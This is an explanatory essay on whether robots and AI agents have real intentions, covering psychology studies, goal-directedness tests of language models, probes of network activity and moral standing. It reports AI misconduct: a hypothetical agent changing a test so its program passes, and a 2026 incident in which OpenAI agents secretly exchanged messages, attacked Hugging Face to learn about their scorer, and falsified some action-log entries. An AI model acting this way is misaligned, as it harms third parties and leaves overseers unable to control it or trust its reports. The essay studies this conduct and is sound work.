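According to the projection view, we should study the observers instead. Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that researchers often confuse: whether robots have minds, whether people think robots have minds, which mental states people ascribe to robots, and whether ascribing those states helps predict what robots will do. The answers can differ. People readily explain that Donald Duck is chasing two chipmunks because he is angry, without believing that a drawing has feelings. People may also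 describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when asked directly.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, measured how people explain a robot's behaviour. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. Each scenario came with a mechanical explanation, such as a problem with calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. Their answers leaned towards mechanical explanations overall but included a substantial number of mental ones.

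The study shows that people sometimes prefer mental explanations, but the slider offered only one alternative each time. It was also hard to write sentences that sounded mechanical. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers had to revise 15 of the 35 original pairs.

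Differences between observers are better evidence for projection, because the robot is the same for all of them. *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, from the Italian Institute of Technology, reports that people's resting electrical brain activity predicted how inclined they were to attribute intentions to the robot iCub. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged interactions between humans and robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute thought, but not emotion, to robots. Western participants showed the opposite pattern.

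In their overview, Freire and colleagues also consider where the habit comes from. One proposal is that evolution made people too quick to detect agents, because missing a predator does more harm than running from a bush. Such a tendency can be useful without being accurate. If running does 1 unit of harm and failing to run from a predator does 100, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. An animal that ran when the chance was 2 per cent would be acting sensibly, even though 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

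Chatbots may trigger this tendency through language. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Before chatbots, almost all the fluent, responsive language people encountered came from other people, so they attribute a mind to a chatbot even when they know it is a program. The overview finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them, but adds that not every such attribution is necessarily mistaken.

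### Labels and movements

If observers only projected intentions onto things, how a thing behaves should matter little. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* (Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of movement with those of labels and appearance. University students watched 12 animations of two figures, each 34 to 45 seconds long, and wrote down what was happening. In four animations the figures moved at random, in four they did things such as chasing or fighting, and in four one figure seemed to respond to the other's state of mind, for example by tricking it. The researchers scored the descriptions from 0 (no deliberate action) to 5 (one figure trying to affect what the other thinks or feels).

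| What viewers saw | Viewers | Random | Goal-directed | Responding to a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles called "Figure X" and "Figure Y" | 46 | 0.41 | 2.24 | 3.89 |
| Triangles called "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" | 42 | 1.20 | 2.51 | 4.08 |
| Stick figures | 38 | 1.48 | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| Stick figures at a higher frame rate | 45 | 0.54 | 2.14 | 3.25 |

Calling the triangles "Mr. X" and "Mr. Y" nearly tripled the score for random movement, which supports the projection view. But the increase was only 0.79 points. With the original labels, changing the movement from random to the kind that suggests a mind raised the score by 3.48 points. For the animations that most suggested a mind, the new labels made no reliable difference, and replacing the triangles with stick figures lowered the scores. Observers therefore seem to project the most when the movement gives little evidence of a mind.

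The size of the label's effect is uncertain. The group that saw the original labels came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to the two labels at random. The scores also depended on the verbs people used, and a label like "Mr. X" may lead someone to write "he is looking for something" without changing what they think of the triangle.

People also attribute intentions based on behaviour when they are playing against a robot. *A Multi-Category Theory of Intention* (Admoni and Scassellati, 2012) describes an experiment in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. When the robot lost and declared "I win!", people tended to say that it was broken. When it changed its hand signal after seeing theirs, they used significantly more active verbs to describe it. The robot claimed a win it had not earned in both cases, but only changing the signal looked like an attempt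 to win.

### A habit can be right

People attribute intentions out of habit, but that does not show that they are wrong. They do the same with each other and are often right. An attribution is evidence of a real intention only if people make it more often for things that have intentions than for things that don't. If people attributed intentions to 90 per cent of the machines that had them and 90 per cent of those that didn't, an attribution would be no evidence at all. If the figures were 90 and 30 per cent, it would be modest evidence, because it would be three times as likely for a machine with intentions as for one without. Nobody knows the actual figures, because measuring them would require an independent way of telling which machines have intentions.

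A more manageable test is whether attributing beliefs and goals to a robot helps people predict its behaviour. Thellman and Ziemke said in 2019 that researchers had largely failed to assess this. They suggest adapting the false-belief tests used with children by asking people to predict where a robot will look for an object that someone moved while the robot was away. If people predict correctly by attributing a false belief to the robot, the attribution is useful. An interpretationist would treat that success as a reason to say the robot really has the belief, but on the inner-state view, it would not show what produced the behaviour.

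Viewers of the animated triangles responded to real structure, but as in the designed kitchen animations, that structure came from whoever made the display. Similarly, the mimic's route through the maze to the cheese makes sense only because another machine had learned to get there. In both cases, an observer who infers a goal from the motion may attribute it to the wrong system.

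## What tests of present AI systems show

A software agent usually has no visible path, but it leaves a record of states and actions that an observer can interpret in the same way. A state is all the information available to the agent at one moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier commands. An action is the next command it issues or message it writes.

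Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent changes one of the tests. If an agent whose goal was a working program would do this 5 per cent of the time, and an agent whose goal was only to pass the tests would do it 60 per cent of the time, the change favours the second goal by 12 to 1. As with the wall in the maze, the change would favour neither goal if both agents would have made it, for example because the mistake was in the test rather than the program.

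It is harder to see how far a command brings a software agent towards its goal than to see a dot approach a door. But unlike viewers of a moving dot, researchers can give the same model many variations of a task, examine the activity inside its network, and read the reasoning that many language models write before they act.

### Trying and being able

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by also testing each ability on its own. They define goal-directedness as a ratio:

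Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If one block is 9 centimetres high and another 8.5, measuring each once ranks them correctly about 66 per cent of the time, and measuring each nine times raises that to about 89 per cent.

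Everitt and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as well as it can. If random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17, and the model's actual towers 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still shorter than its abilities would have allowed.

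The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. One task was to build two towers of similar height while the program replaced 20 per cent of the models' actions with random ones. This ranking also largely matched how persistently the models rebuilt a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models.

This consistency counts against the projection view, because a ranking that existed only in observers' minds would not be expected to hold across tasks. It fits interpretationism, which treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. But the scores cover only the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained the models to keep their output short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly directed at building the tower, or it may be directed at both building the tower and finishing. In the terms of the maze models,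 it could have a low β or a high penalty per measurement. All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores do not describe current systems.

### Rewards and preferences recovered from text

Researchers can apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model by treating the text so far as the state and the next words as the action. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses this approach to infer the implicit reward functions that guide language models. One method it describes, apprenticeship learning, looks for the weighted sum of features that separates the model's behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin.

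Here too, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewarded a model only for politeness, but its polite replies are also short. On scales from 0 to 1, its replies average 0.9 for both politeness and brevity, and the alternatives average 0.3 for both. A reward for either trait alone separates the model's replies from the alternatives by 0.6. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, weighting the two traits equally gives the widest margin, 0.85. Someone using the method would therefore conclude that the model values brevity as much as politeness.

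Developers know what they rewarded in training, so a reward inferred from a language model's behavior can be checked against the actual one, which is impossible with people. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another benchmark: cognitive models of how people infer each other's goals. But even recovering the training reward perfectly would not show that the network contains it.

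*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes a stronger claim about what models value. It tests whether a single utility function could produce all of a model's stated preferences across many scenarios. No utility function could if the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose between each pair by coin toss would avoid such cycles 75 per cent of the time with three outcomes, but only about once in 10 million tries with ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs. The paper also checks whether the preferences have the expected utility property. For example, if one outcome is worth 10 to a model and another is worth 0, an even chance of either should be worth 5.

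*Utility Engineering* reports that language models appear to form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. An interpretationist can treat this as evidence of real preferences, because a short description now predicts many choices. The paper also raises the rival possibility that models are "merely parroting opinions". Coherence rules out random answers but not imitation, because a model that always answered like one consistent person would have that person's utility function, just as the mimic at the fork in the maze behaves as if it had learned about the cheese itself.

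Stated preferences are also weaker evidence than actions. A model that must pick one outcome from every pair will state a preference even when it would do nothing to bring about either one. A better test would check whether a model gives something up to get the outcome it says it prefers when it is free to act.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

On the inner-state view, researchers need to find a state that represents the goal and guides what the system does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids like those in Baker and colleagues' experiments. The model received each grid as text and chose one step at a time.

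On grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97 per cent of the model's steps were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on grids of 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for a particular corner.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted steps were towards the key. An observer using inverse planning might conclude that the key was a subgoal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

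The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activity. Each probe received the activity from just before the model began its reasoning, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best kind of probe was correct about 70 to 76 per cent of the time. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

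On average, 58 per cent of the model's steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on this blurred, decoded map. These mistakes resemble that of the student who walks round a building to look for a food truck that isn't there. But some matches would occur by chance, because the model has only four possible moves and often two are equally good. Over all its steps, the real grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5.

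A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model uses what the probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in the current run with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer, at the points where the probes had decoded the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it answers. Replacing all the activity where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so that result does not identify a specific state that represents the goal.

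These preliminary experiments only partly support the inner-state view. The network contains information about where the goal is, but no one has shown that this information, in the form the probes found, guides the network's steps. Arghal and colleagues cite a more successful search by Li and colleagues (2023), who studied a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions, though such a representation is closer to a belief than to a goal.

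Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the model's next ten steps from its activity. Their best probe got the first step right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For the first five steps together, the probe did better with activity from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a low standard, however, because routes often continue in a straight line and a probe that detected only the direction of the goal would also beat it. If the network does contain a plan, that plan could be an intention, but someone would still have to show that the model keeps to it after a push, as most of the students did on their way to a restaurant.

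### Reading motives from logs

Models do not always act on their written reasoning, even though it seems to be the most direct evidence of what they are trying to do. In Everitt and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so.

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did it. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way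 to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents might have been looking for answers to steal, or for information about the automatic scorer that would decide whether they passed. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn about the scorer. Some of its evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the reasons it found in each agent's reasoning, and an agent could have more than one.

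| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI model had to choose each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

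What the agents already knew supports the same reading. To pass, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag, which it was supposed to obtain by exploiting one particular weakness. Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting it, so they had little reason to steal them. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not running this check, and METR believes that they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An observer who assumed the agents knew there was no such check could not explain why they spent days working to understand and deceive the scorer, but their false belief explains it.

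One agent that coordinated many others also seemed to lose interest in the attack after the agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this suggests the attack was only a means to another end. But the record ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

Other readings are possible. Records of earlier attempts could contain a solution as well as clues about the scorer, and METR says it was often hard to tell which the system was looking for. One of the investigators wrote a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This is compatible with METR's conclusion if the system was learning about the scorer in order to pass.

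Many agents may have joined without a clear plan. METR found that they often could not say how the attack would help them, and hoped only to find something interesting to share. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

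Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Several of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing, and one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so taking the risk may not have shown a goal of helping others. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

The labels are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them, and other copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators did not have time to check its labels carefully.

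The agents' reasoning was not always a good guide to their actions either. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. They did not seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, though, so they had less reason to write it for show. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries in the record of their actions, although every case that METR found was a small test. An observer of software therefore cannot always assume that the recorded trajectory is accurate.

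The most informative test would be to repeat the situation after telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked. If they then did not attack Hugging Face, they had probably attacked it the first time to get information about the scorer. METR could not run this test with the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident.

An interpretationist can regard this as a strong case of machine intention, since one goal and one false belief explain much of what hundreds of agents did over several days. The inner-state view also requires evidence of what happened inside the agents' networks, but METR studied only what the agents wrote and did. It is also unclear whether the goal belonged to each agent or to the whole group. Agents that gave up their own chances are easier to explain if it belonged to the group.

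### Agency and moral standing

If a machine has real intentions, it might also have moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. One argument for this relies on desire-based theories of welfare, which hold that a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants. On these theories, a machine that wanted something could be worse off for not getting it, even if it felt nothing. Another argument, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, is that we owe respect to any being that can choose its own ends and act on reasons.

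Having a goal can't be enough, because a thermostat would then qualify. A defender of these arguments can require a stronger kind of agency, in which a system commits to plans, reflects on its goals and revises them for reasons. The experiments with blocks and grids do not test for this, because the researchers supplied the goal in the prompt. The agents in the Hugging Face incident chose many of their own subgoals, but OpenAI set the task they were trying to pass.

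The opposing argument is that moral standing requires sentience. If a being can't feel anything, nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it, however skilfully it pursues its goals. Freire and colleagues point out that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience, and that a system with agency need not have experience, welfare or moral standing. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

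When agents gave up their own tasks, other agents called this a "sacrifice". On a desire-based theory, an agent that wanted to pass lost something by giving up its chance. On the sentience view, it lost something only if it could feel, and the word "sacrifice" is poor evidence of feeling, because a model trained on human writing would probably use it either way.

Desire theorists can ask us to imagine a person who has lost all feeling but still cares about finishing a book. Burning the manuscript seems to wrong her, not only her readers. Someone who thinks sentience is necessary can reply that we have trouble imagining her without feelings, and that our reaction depends on the disappointment we can't help picturing.

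The dispute about intentions also matters more under some theories of moral standing than others. Anyone who accepts both interpretationism and a desire-based theory of standing must give some moral weight to every machine whose behaviour is best explained by desires. People who find this absurd can reject either view. If standing requires sentience, a machine could have all the intentions its behaviour suggests and still lack interests of its own.
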